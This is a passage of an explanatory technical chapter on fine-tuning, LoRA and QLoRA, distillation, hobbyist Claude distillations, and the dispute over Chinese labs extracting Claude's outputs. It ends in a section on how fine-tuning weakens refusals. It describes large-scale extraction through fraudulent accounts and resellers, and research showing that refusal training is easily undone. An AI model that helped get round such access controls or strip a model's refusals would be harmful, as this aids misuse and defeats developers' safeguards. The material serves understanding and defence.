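Full fine-tuning, like quantisation-aware training, takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight. *ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019) breaks this down into two bytes for the weight, two for its gradient, four for a more precise copy of the weight and eight for Adam's two averages. A model with 7 billion parameters therefore needs 14 GB for use but 112 GB for training, which is more than the 80 GB on an H100 GPU.

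Here too, the precise copy lets small steps add up. In the most common 16-bit format, values near 0.12 are about 0.0005 apart, so a step of 0.00003 would be lost to rounding. Developers can save memory elsewhere. *M+Adam* (2026) counts 10 bytes per weight, with the averages in 16 bits and the working copy left out, while *BAdam* (2024) counts 18, with gradients in 32 bits.

These totals exclude activations, the intermediate results that the program keeps for the backward pass. For a model of 1.5 billion parameters reading 32 texts of about 1,000 tokens each, Rajbhandari and colleagues put activations at 60 GB, or about 8 GB if the program recomputes most of them when needed.

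### LoRA: training a small correction

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of this cost. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, guessed that although a table of weights is complicated, the change that fine-tuning makes to it might be simple, because the model already has most of the ability that a new task needs. If so, the product of two thin tables could approximate the change.

Let $W$ have $d$ rows and $k$ columns. LoRA freezes $W$ and trains a table $B$ of size $d \times r$ and a table $A$ of size $r \times k$, where the rank $r$ is a small number that the developer picks. The adapted table is

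$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA,$$

and $\alpha$ is a constant, often 32, that sets the strength of the correction. At rank 1, every row of $BA$ is a multiple of the same single row. Each extra rank allows one more independent pattern. $A$ starts with random numbers and $B$ with zeros, so $BA$ is zero at first and training begins from exactly the original model.

For a table of 4,096 by 4,096, full fine-tuning adjusts 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 16, LoRA trains $4{,}096 \times 16$ numbers in $B$ and as many in $A$. The total is 131,072, or 0.8% as many as full fine-tuning adjusts, and only these need gradients and running averages. If the same ratio held across a 7-billion-parameter model, the frozen weights would take 14 GB of memory, and the adapter's weights, gradients and running averages would take another 0.9 GB, not counting activations.

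LoRA also reduces the computation, though by less. Running data forwards through a table, passing the gradient back through it and computing the gradient for its weights each take about the same amount of arithmetic. LoRA skips the last step for the frozen table, so it needs slightly more than two-thirds of the arithmetic of full fine-tuning, according to *LoRA Without Regret*, by the AI company Thinking Machines.

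Hu and colleagues cut the memory needed to fine-tune GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, from 1.2 terabytes to 350 GB. Each adapter file was about 35 MB, so a hundred specialised versions would take up 354 GB instead of 35 terabytes. An operator can keep one base model in memory and swap adapters, or add $BA$ into the weights permanently. The merged model runs at the original speed, and its file looks like that of any fully fine-tuned model.

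### QLoRA: fine-tuning on one card

With LoRA, the frozen weights take up most of the remaining memory, but they don't need to be stored precisely. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) stores them in four bits and trains a 16-bit adapter on top. The program converts the weights to 16 bits as each multiplication needs them. The gradient passes through them to the adapter, but training changes only the adapter, so rounding to four bits can't erase small updates.

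The permitted four-bit values lie closer together near zero, as in MXFP4, and the method quantises the scales too, as the k-quants do. This brings storage to 4.127 bits per weight, so a 65-billion-parameter model takes up about 34 GB.

The memory needed to fine-tune such a model fell from more than 780 GB to less than 48 GB, the capacity of one professional graphics card. Dettmers and colleagues trained a chatbot of this size, Guanaco, in 24 hours on such a card, and a 33-billion-parameter version in under 12 hours on a consumer one. The larger Guanaco reached 99.3% of ChatGPT's score on a short chat test judged by GPT-4, but that figure overstates Guanaco's ability. In a tournament with the same judge, Guanaco was rated 1,022 and GPT-4 1,348, which implies that Guanaco would win about one match in eight between them. Dettmers and colleagues themselves concluded that chatbot benchmarks of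 the time were untrustworthy, though the memory saving doesn't depend on those benchmarks.

*FinLoRA* (2024), which adapts models to finance, measured how much memory the method needs, which helps determine whether ordinary hardware can run it. Fine-tuning Llama 3 8B took 30.9 GB with 16-bit weights and 8.3 GB with four-bit weights, while the 70-billion-parameter version fitted into 42.8 GB. OpenAI's model card for *gpt-oss-20b*, the base of the military derivative EdgeRunner 20B, states that the model can be fine-tuned on consumer hardware.

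### What an adapter gives up

Hu and colleagues reported that LoRA matched or beat full fine-tuning, but some of the early evidence for this was unsound. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) describes a 2022 re-examination, which found that studies often used the same questions to choose their best version and to report its results. With separate questions for choosing and reporting, LoRA trailed full fine-tuning by 0.7 to 1.9 percentage points on tasks with more than 1,000 training examples.

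Thinking Machines returned to the question in 2025, testing ranks from 1 to 512 and tuning the learning rate separately for every condition. LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium data sets but fell behind when the data held more information than the adapters could store. Hu and colleagues had adapted only the attention tables, which mix information between positions in the text. Thinking Machines found that adapters on the other large tables in each layer did clearly better with the same number of trained weights. LoRA also needed a learning rate about ten times higher than full fine-tuning did, so anyone who used the same rate for both would have underrated LoRA.

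In all 72 matched comparisons by O'Neill and colleagues, full fine-tuning reached a loss at least as low as LoRA's on examples kept out of training. LoRA still achieved a median of 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement, and its answers did as well or better when another model graded them. Raising LoRA's rank above 64 hardly helped. In related experiments by Baseten, the researchers' employer, adapters of rank 1 and 4 began to run out of capacity and lag at 30,000 examples, but larger ones did not.

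For most specialist projects, then, the choice of method has little effect on the score, but it may affect things the score doesn't measure. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that the two methods produce weights with very different structures. In a small comparison in *Donors and Recipients* (2025), the average difference between the methods was 0.04 points, but a particular score moved in the same direction under both only about 67% of the time. Two derivatives with equal average scores can therefore fail on different questions.

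### Style and skill

Style is the easiest to change, because a model can already write in many styles and fine-tuning only has to make one of them more likely. Dettmers and colleagues got a better chatbot from 9,000 good conversations than from 450,000 examples of a more academic kind. They also found that high scores on a general-knowledge test did not predict high scores for chat, or the reverse.

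Developers use preference tuning when people can recognise a good answer more easily than they can write one. Each example has a prompt and two answers, one of which a person or another model has preferred. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other. It compares both probabilities with those from the starting model, which discourages the new model from changing too much.

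Teaching a model a skill such as solving equations requires worked solutions or reinforcement learning. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to one problem and a program gives each a reward, for example 1 for a correct result and 0 for a wrong one. The program then subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. If two answers out of eight are correct, each correct one gets +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25, and training makes the tokens of the correct answers more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely. If all eight are wrong, every value is zero and the model learns nothing, so the method can only strengthen what the model sometimes does already.

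A reward provides roughly one bit of information per answer. Thinking Machines trained on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 answers each, or about 320,000 bits in total. A rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has 3 million weights, enough to hold that information, and it matched full fine-tuning. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes reinforcement-learning runs in which LoRA moved the weights only about a seventh as far as full fine-tuning did and left the input and output vocabulary tables unchanged.

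### Knowledge, and how to make questions from documents

New facts are harder to add, because a model that has read a fact once usually can't answer a question about it. Developers therefore turn manuals or reports into many training examples before fine-tuning.

A program splits the documents into passages. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, cut Wikipedia articles on the events of 2024 into passages of 200 tokens. Short passages keep each question specific, but a question that needs facts from two distant pages will never arise. A language model then writes questions and answers for each passage. Yang and colleagues asked GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 for two questions each and collected more than 10,000. The generator need not be large: *Synthetic Mixed Training* (2026) uses Llama 3.1 8B. (Training on answers that another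 model wrote is also a form of distillation.)

Filtering should remove duplicates, answers that the passage doesn't support, and questions that make no sense without it, such as "What does the second paragraph describe?" Some developers repair faulty examples instead. O'Neill and colleagues had an evaluator grade each draft and explain its faults, and a model revise it until it passed. Their final tests used the same criteria, so they caution that the judge isn't independent of the training data.

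The last step is to remove training data that overlaps with the test. A search for long runs of shared words finds copied questions but misses reworded ones. If the aim is to teach a skill, the developer can set whole documents aside for the test before generating the training data. This won't work if the aim is to teach knowledge, because the test has to ask about facts that the training covered. The test questions must instead differ from the training questions in what they ask, which is difficult because two models writing questions about the same 200 tokens will often pick the same fact.

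For one experiment with Llama 3 8B, *SPA* (2026) describes generating 455 million tokens of training text, about 350 times the length of the source documents, to train the model on the same material in many wordings. Some methods need less text. The one in *DKL* (2026) came within 2.24% of its best result with an eighth of the generated data.

### When retrieval does better

The alternative to training is retrieval-augmented generation, which leaves the model unchanged. A program searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the prompt. Yang and colleagues compared this with two kinds of training. The scores are the percentages of four-option questions about 2024 events answered correctly, so guessing would give about 25%.

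| Model | Unaided | Trained on the articles | Retrieval | Trained on questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 27.6 | 32.0 | 65.4 | 81.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 27.8 | 32.9 | 67.2 | 83.2 |
| Llama 2 7B Instruct | 32.6 | 39.2 | 75.3 | 88.4 |

The gains in the right-hand column may overstate how much fine-tuning taught the models about the events. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the training questions and GPT-4 the test questions, but both worked from the same passages, so some questions must be near-duplicates. The tuned models may also have learned how language models tend to write wrong options. Training on half of the events and testing on the other half would show how much of the score didn't depend on knowing the events.

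The weak result for training on the articles also needs a caveat, because Yang and colleagues adapted only some of the attention tables and used a learning rate of 0.00001, a hundredth of the best rate that O'Neill and colleagues found for LoRA. Training does much better with many generated rewordings of the documents. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that this training gave Llama 3 8B more than 80% of the improvement that retrieval gave, and that combining the two worked better still.

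Retrieval remains the better default for facts. *A Survey on Retrieval And Structuring Augmented Generation with Large Language Models* (2025) cites evaluations in which it consistently beat fine-tuning, both on facts the models had seen before and on new ones. An owner can also correct or delete a document in a minute, and a reader can check the passage behind an answer. But if the search returns the wrong passage, the model will still quote it, as *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) warns. Splitting documents into passages also scatters the evidence, and *Generation-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that retrieving the few best matches doesn't guarantee finding all of it.

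Training works better than retrieval when an answer depends on the whole collection. In a pilot on people's personal notes, *CRMA* (2026) found that small fine-tuned models were better at drawing inferences than a retrieval system that used a much stronger model to read the passages. Long prompts also take time to process on a phone. Yang and colleagues gave their models four passages of up to 1,000 tokens each. At the speed PrismML measured for binary Bonsai 27B, an iPhone would take about 36 seconds to read them before it began to answer.

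### Merging fine-tuned models

Merging can be more selective than the weighted average given earlier. Subtracting the base weights $\theta_0$ from each fine-tuned set $\theta_i$ leaves the change that training made, and the merged model adds these changes together:

$$\theta = \theta_0 + \sum_i \lambda_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_0).$$

The numbers $\lambda_i$ set how much of each change to include. With two models and $\lambda$ values that sum to 1, the formula reduces to that average. For a LoRA adapter, the change is $\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$.

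A negative $\lambda$ removes a behaviour. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022), Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting change from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, with little loss of fluency. Merging works less well when the changes move the same weights in opposite directions, and a merged model needs testing on every task that the models it combines did well.

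### How fine-tuning goes wrong

Fine-tuning can make a model lose abilities it had before, which is called forgetting. The score on the new task doesn't measure this, so a developer has to repeat the old tests. When O'Neill and colleagues tried each of their specialised models on the other three customers' tasks, every average score was 5 to 44 points below the untuned model's. General instruction-following also got worse. The untuned 8-billion-parameter model followed 78% of the prompts in a test of strict instructions. After full fine-tuning on customer-support data, it followed 73% with two passes through the examples and 34% with eight. In *CRMA*, a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on its first task fell from 86% to between 74% and 78% after it learned a second. A model can lose its tendency to refuse certain requests in the same way.

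Researchers disagree about whether LoRA protects against this. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) cites evidence that it does, while O'Neill and colleagues saw about the same decline with both methods. They had tuned LoRA's learning rate carefully, and an adapter that learns more may also forget more.

When a model overfits, its loss on the training examples keeps falling while its loss on examples held out of training starts to rise. In the same experiments, the held-out loss was lowest after about two passes through the training data and by the eighth had risen by 40% to 120% on the harder tasks. The graded quality of the answers did not fall, so a developer who watched only the task score would have kept training and ended up with a model that followed instructions less well. More data is a better use of the same computing time than more passes. Training on 10,000 different examples,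 instead of repeating 5,000, lowered the loss in all 12 comparisons, by 16% on average.

Fine-tuning can damage reasoning models in a more specific way. If the training answers contain no reasoning traces, each example makes the model more likely to answer without reasoning first. The signs are shorter traces and lower scores on multi-step problems while the score on the target task rises. O'Neill and colleagues leave open how large this effect is. The obvious precaution is to include traces in the training examples.

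Contamination, where the training data includes test questions or close variants, raises a model's score without improving its ability. It can happen long before fine-tuning. Thinking Machines used Llama for its main mathematics experiments because Alibaba had trained Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 on material that improves their mathematics, which made it hard to tell what reinforcement learning had added. A contaminated model does well on the published questions and noticeably worse on reworded or new ones. The most trustworthy test of a specialist model is therefore one that its developer wrote after the training data was fixed and has never put online.

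## Distillation: training a small model on a larger model's answers

Fine-tuning needs examples, and a stronger model can write them far more cheaply than people can. How developers distil a stronger model (the teacher) into a smaller one (the student) depends on what they can get from the teacher. A developer who has the teacher's weights can see the probability it assigns to every possible next token, while a customer of a closed model usually gets only the text.

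### Learning from probabilities

At each position in a text, the teacher gives token $i$ a probability $p_i$ and the student gives it $q_i$. Training reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's:

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

Suppose only three tokens are possible. The teacher gives them 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The divergence is

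$$0.7\ln\tfrac{0.7}{0.5} + 0.2\ln\tfrac{0.2}{0.3} + 0.1\ln\tfrac{0.1}{0.2} = 0.2355 - 0.0811 - 0.0693 \approx 0.085 \text{ nats,}$$

where a nat, the unit that natural logarithms produce, is about 1.44 bits. The gradient for each of the student's scores is simply $q_i - p_i$, which gives −0.2, +0.1 and +0.1, so training raises the first token's score and lowers the other two until the probabilities match.

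Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described the method in 2015 in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, and argued that even the small probabilities are worth learning. In an example on the blog of MindStudio, a software company, a teacher shown a handwritten 2 gives a 90% probability to "2" and small probabilities to "3" and "7", from which a student can learn that these digits look alike. To give these small probabilities more weight, developers divide both models' scores by a number called the temperature before turning them into probabilities. At a temperature of 2, teacher probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 become 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20.

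Storing the teacher's probabilities for every token in a 150,000-token vocabulary, at 16 bits each, takes 300 kilobytes per position, or 150 terabytes for a text of 500 million tokens. Developers therefore store only the few highest probabilities at each position, or run the teacher alongside the student during training. The two models also need the same vocabulary, or some way to match their vocabularies.

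### Learning from text alone

A developer who has only the teacher's text fine-tunes the student on it in the ordinary way. If the teacher wrote the first token in the example, the loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.69, and the gradient is −0.5, +0.3 and +0.2. If the teacher wrote the third token, the gradient is +0.5, +0.3 and −0.8, which pushes the student towards the teacher's least likely choice. Weighted by how often the teacher writes each token, the average gradient is again exactly −0.2, +0.1 and +0.1. Text therefore carries the same information as the probabilities, but with a lot of noise, so the student needs many more examples to learn it.

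Training on a larger model's answers works with any teacher model that answers questions, even if its vocabulary differs from the small model's. The developer can also check the answers and discard the wrong ones before training.

### On-policy distillation

A student trained on the teacher's text learns only from the teacher's choices. In use, it has to continue its own text, and an early mistake can lead to text unlike anything in its training data. In on-policy distillation, the student generates the answers and the teacher scores each token, for example by $\ln(p_i/q_i)$. In the example, the student scores +0.34 for picking the first token and −0.69 for picking the third.

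On-policy distillation gives the student far more information than ordinary reinforcement learning, which provides only one reward per answer. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compared the two methods on an 8-billion-parameter model that had already learned from a teacher's text and scored 55.0 on the 2024 AIME. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6 in 17,920 GPU-hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4 in 1,800.

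This method needs the teacher's probabilities for text that the teacher did not write, so it doesn't work with an API that returns only text. A closed teacher can still grade whole answers, which is a cruder substitute.

### Pruning a large model and retraining it

A student can be made by pruning, which means removing parts of the teacher, rather than starting from random numbers or an unrelated model. Unlike most students, a pruned model shares weights with its teacher. In *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024), Muralidharan and colleagues at NVIDIA cut a 15-billion-parameter model to 8 and 4 billion. They ran sample text through the model to find the parts that contributed least, removed them, and retrained the rest with the original as the teacher. Each smaller model needed up to 40 times fewer training tokens than one trained from scratch. Meta used much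 the same method to make the 1- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2, which are intended for phones.

### DeepSeek's R1 students

DeepSeek released the best-known text-only distillations with its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. It collected about 800,000 examples, roughly 600,000 of them with reasoning traces, and fine-tuned six existing Qwen and Llama models on them without reinforcement learning. The table gives the scores from the paper *DeepSeek-R1*. GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

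| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen 7B, distilled | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Llama 8B, distilled | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen 14B, distilled | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen 32B, distilled | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Llama 70B, distilled | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
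| R1 (671B) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

The comparison between the two 32-billion-parameter models is the most informative because both started from the same weights. One was trained on R1's solutions, while the other found its own over more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The model trained on R1's solutions scored higher on every test, with a lead of almost 26 points on AIME. The smallest student model scored well only on MATH-500, the easiest of the four tests.

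DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that allows anyone to distil it, and others soon found that distillation could work with much less data. Muennighoff and colleagues, in *s1* (2025), fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from Google's Gemini. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 cards and raised the model's AIME 2024 score from 26.7% to 50.0%, or 56.7% when they also made it reason for longer. More data still helped small models, and *OpenThoughts* (Guha and colleagues, 2025) used 1.2 million examples to bring a 7-billion-parameter model to 53% on the 2025 AIME, 15 points above DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size.

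Distillation is now also an ordinary step in building large models, and American developers sometimes use Chinese models as teachers. Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for Inkling, the model it released in July 2026, according to Fortune's *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). Researchers linked to the PLA also use distillation.

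### Qwythos-9B

Hobbyists and small firms have used DeepSeek's method with closed American models as teachers. One example is Qwythos-9B, which the developer Empero documents in a model card on Hugging Face. Empero fine-tuned every text-processing weight of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B on what it describes as more than 500 million tokens of Claude Mythos and Claude Fable traces, named after Anthropic's most capable models. Empero's own tool, "rethink", generated the reasoning text, so the student learned to imitate reasoning that Claude did not write.

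Empero's headline result is a gain of 34 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Test | Qwen3.5-9B, as Empero measured it | Qwythos-9B |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 23.2 | 57.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics), strict format | 51 | 81 |
| GSM8K, any format | 67 | 86 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 47 | 49 |
| GPQA Diamond | 63 | 58 |

MMLU questions have four options, so guessing would score 25, slightly above the 23 that Empero gives for the base model. The same model scored 63 on GPQA Diamond, which is much harder and also has four options. Alibaba reports 81.7 on GPQA Diamond in its model card for Qwen3.5-9B, and 82.5 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options. A model with those scores does not score 23 on the original MMLU. Qwythos's 57.5 is also well below what the base model should get, so Qwythos has probably not improved on it.

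The most likely cause is how Empero ran the test. By default, the program it used scores MMLU by comparing the probabilities of the letters A to D as the next token, without letting the model write anything first. Qwen3.5-9B normally reasons before answering, so those probabilities mean little. On GPQA Diamond, where both models could reason first, Qwythos scored five points lower, but with only 100 questions that difference could easily be chance.

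The GSM8K gain is too large to be chance, but at least part of it comes from formatting, since it shrinks from 30 points to 19 when answers in any format count. A base score of 67 on school mathematics is also suspiciously low for such a model. If the test cut off long answers, for instance, a model that reasoned at length would have lost marks on questions it could solve.

Empero also reports that Qwythos answered all seven questions correctly with web search and a Python interpreter, but it didn't give the base model the same questions. The advertised context of a million tokens comes from a configuration-file setting that Alibaba also recommends for the base model. Empero tested the context only up to about 137,000 tokens.

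The model card doesn't link to the training data or explain how Empero got it. Fortune quotes Fable's price as $50 per million output tokens. At that price, 500 million tokens would cost $25,000, although an unknown share of them are prompts and text from "rethink". Outsiders can't tell how much of the data came from Claude.

### Qwable-v1

The model card for Qwable-v1, also on Hugging Face, discloses much more. A developer who goes by lordx64 first fine-tuned Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 3 billion active parameters, on reasoning traces from Claude Opus 4.7. The developer then trained a LoRA adapter on 4,659 examples from Claude Fable 5. This second step took 14.1 hours on one H200, a data-centre graphics card, and cost about $70. A compressed version of the final model is 18 GB and runs on a gaming graphics card.

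A group called TeichAI had recorded the underlying sessions, which were essentially one programmer's week with Anthropic's coding agent. Most involve web pages and games, and 81% of the examples end in a tool call. Anthropic's API hid Fable's reasoning, so another group, Glint-Research, added reasoning text afterwards. This student model, too, therefore learns to copy invented reasoning rather than Fable's own.

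Every benchmark on the card is marked "pending". The developer checked only that the model writes tool calls in the new format, which it does if the prompt asks for them. Even then, it makes up tool names instead of using the ones in the training data. The card says Qwable won't beat the earlier Opus distillation at pure reasoning but claims, without measurements, that it outperforms ordinary Qwen3.6 at agentic coding.

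Judging by its training recipe, Qwable may well have learned little more than a format. The adapter covers only the attention tables, which Thinking Machines found to be the weaker choice, and the learning rate of 0.00002 is a fiftieth of the best rate that O'Neill and colleagues found for LoRA. Training on at most 4,096 tokens per example also loses much of the longest sessions, which run to about 74,000 tokens.

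Empero used the same traces for a different model with a similar name, Qwable-9B-Claude-Fable-5. According to its Hugging Face card, the loss on 100 held-out examples fell from 0.743 to 0.713, and about 27 of 34 test answers were clean and correct. The loss measures how well the model predicts Claude's wording, not whether its code works. Again, the base model wasn't run on the same test.

### The dispute over large-scale extraction

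Anthropic alleges that Chinese companies have done the same thing on a far larger scale. According to its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of fewer than 700 per account, no more than an ordinary heavy user might send, so the pattern shows only across many accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, but says the labs bought access from resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of other customers.

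Anthropic attributes over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Most of them were meant to elicit programming and tool use. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning, and asked it to write out the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

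If Moonshot's exchanges averaged 1,000 tokens, they would total 3.4 billion tokens, whereas Moonshot trained its earlier Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion. Most of Kimi's knowledge therefore can't have come from Claude. But a small amount of data late in training can matter a great deal, as DeepSeek showed with 800,000 examples.

Other American companies made similar complaints that month. OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and were harvesting its models' outputs, according to Just Security. Mahmood confirms in written testimony to the committee that OpenAI delivered a memo. Google reported an attack that used 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare. The three Chinese labs had not replied publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

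The argument grew after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in mid-July. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote on X that the government had "information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic’s Fable" to develop K3, according to Reuters' *China’s Moonshot tapped Anthropic’s Fable for latest AI model, official says* (2026). Chow (2026) pointed out in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that Kratsios presented no evidence.

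Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable had become public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days deserved a world record. Shen (2026) reports his reply in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, along with objections from outside experts, who called the accusation reckless and noted that copyright doesn't cover a model's output.

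Xian's objection fails, but that isn't evidence that Moonshot used Fable. Nobody could train a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from scratch in 15 days, but fine-tuning a nearly finished one on another model's answers takes much less time. Moonshot could also have had access to Fable five weeks before K3 came out. The Qwable card on Hugging Face dates the collection of its Fable traces to between 10 and 22 June, when Anthropic suspended the model, and dates tests of the finished Qwable to 15 June.

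China's Commerce Ministry rejected the allegation and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. In September, three American security agencies accused six Chinese firms of systematic extraction since late 2024. Their advisory lists the models each firm targeted and how it disguised its requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Anthropic's list had grown to seven labs by then, and WDEZ reports that the company linked the largest campaign to Alibaba. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) mentions one case of illicit distillation involving its Fable or Mythos class of models.

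There is fairly good evidence that people connected with these labs queried Claude on a large scale. Anthropic describes shared payment methods, synchronised traffic, and request data that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and it says other companies saw the same actors. But it published no logs for outsiders to check, and it has an interest in the matter, since it competes with these labs and campaigns for export controls on chips. The evidence that the answers went into training is weaker, because only the labs know what they trained on. There is almost no public evidence of how much of Kimi's ability came from Claude.

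Part of the disagreement is over what to call distillation. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) explains that the White House treats small-scale or authorised distillation as normal but calls it theft when it involves fake accounts. The training is the same in both cases. Kratsios has also argued that distilled models' abilities may not hold up as detection improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). This argument can only apply to future models, since a model that has already been trained keeps what it has learned.

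### What passes to the student

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) is the best-known evidence that students copy a larger model's confident style more than its competence. The researchers fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70% of the students' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better, but the students had hardly improved on tests with known answers. On one set of factual questions, training on ChatGPT's answers to a broad range of prompts lowered the 13-billion-parameter model's score from 20 to 15, while ChatGPT scored 31.

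In the same experiments, however, the model's score rose to 27 when the researchers trained it on ChatGPT's answers to questions like those in the test. A student can get much better at a narrow task if the teacher's examples cover it, which explains much of the later success. R1's students had the further advantage of training on reasoning traces, which contain the intermediate steps as well as the answer.

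Models distilled from R1 also seem to have gained real ability. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue and colleagues (2025) gave models many attempts at each problem. With enough attempts, models trained by reinforcement learning solved no more problems than their base models, but a distilled model solved more than its base model.

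The student may learn from a trace mainly how to organise its reasoning. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025), Li, Cao and colleagues found that training on traces with wrong final answers lowered accuracy by only 3.2 points, whereas shuffling or deleting steps lowered it severely. So the invented reasoning in Qwythos and Qwable could be useful if its steps follow from one another, but someone would have to compare it with real traces to find out.

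Distillation transfers facts much less well. In May 2025 DeepSeek trained Qwen3-8B Base, the version without Alibaba's later fine-tuning, on traces from an updated R1. The result scored 86.0 on AIME 2024, against 76.0 for Alibaba's finished Qwen3-8B. On GPQA Diamond, which depends more on knowledge, DeepSeek's version scored 61.1 and Alibaba's 62.0. This is partly due to size. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, estimated that a model can store about two bits of factual knowledge per parameter, so a 9-billion-parameter student could store about a hundredth as much as a trillion-parameter teacher. A search tool can partly compensate. In Empero's own review, Qwythos without a search tool made several factual errors, including a medical one that could harm a patient.

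Very small students also have trouble with long reasoning. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) found in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* that models of up to 3 billion parameters often learned more from short solutions or from a smaller teacher. A stronger teacher isn't always better for larger students either. *OpenThoughts* got better results with the 32-billion-parameter QwQ as the teacher than with R1, even though R1 itself scores higher. Busbridge and colleagues (2025) found in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, using controlled training runs, that a student can get worse when the gap between it and its teacher is too wide.

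A distilled model should have uneven abilities if it improves mainly on tasks the teacher's examples cover. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this as an explanation for K3's weak results on cyberattack tests, since Moonshot may have collected Claude's answers on programming and general knowledge but not on hacking. The results fit that explanation, but a lab that had never used Claude would get the same results if its training data included little hacking material.

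## What happens to safeguards when a model is altered

A company that serves a model from its own computers can filter what users send and what they get back. A downloaded model usually has only the safeguards that training put into its weights, chiefly a tendency to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning, quantisation and distillation can all weaken that tendency, even when the person doing them doesn't intend it.

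### Why refusals are easy to lose

A model learns most of what it knows, including harmful material, from the huge collection of text it is first trained on. A much shorter round of training later teaches it to refuse harmful requests, but doesn't delete that knowledge. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that this later training mainly teaches the model to connect its recognition of a harmful request to a refusal, and that the connection depends heavily on a few patterns in the network's last layers. Anyone who trains the model further changes the same weights that the refusal training adjusted.

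A model that has lost its refusals may still recognise harmful requests. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, tested this on 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models. For each original model, they trained a simple classifier to tell harmful requests from harmless ones using the model's internal activations, and applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the classifier was at least 97.7% accurate in every version, including those that complied with most harmful requests. At the last token before the answer, it missed a median of 39% of harmful requests in the versions whose refusals had weakened. These versions still encoded whether a request was harmful, but that information had less influence on how their answers began.

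Guo and colleagues found that refusals are easy to restore. Training on a few safety examples brought them back, and starting each answer with a fixed refusal-style phrase cut harmful answers by half without any training. These methods help only if the model's owner wants it to refuse.

### Fine-tuning on harmless data

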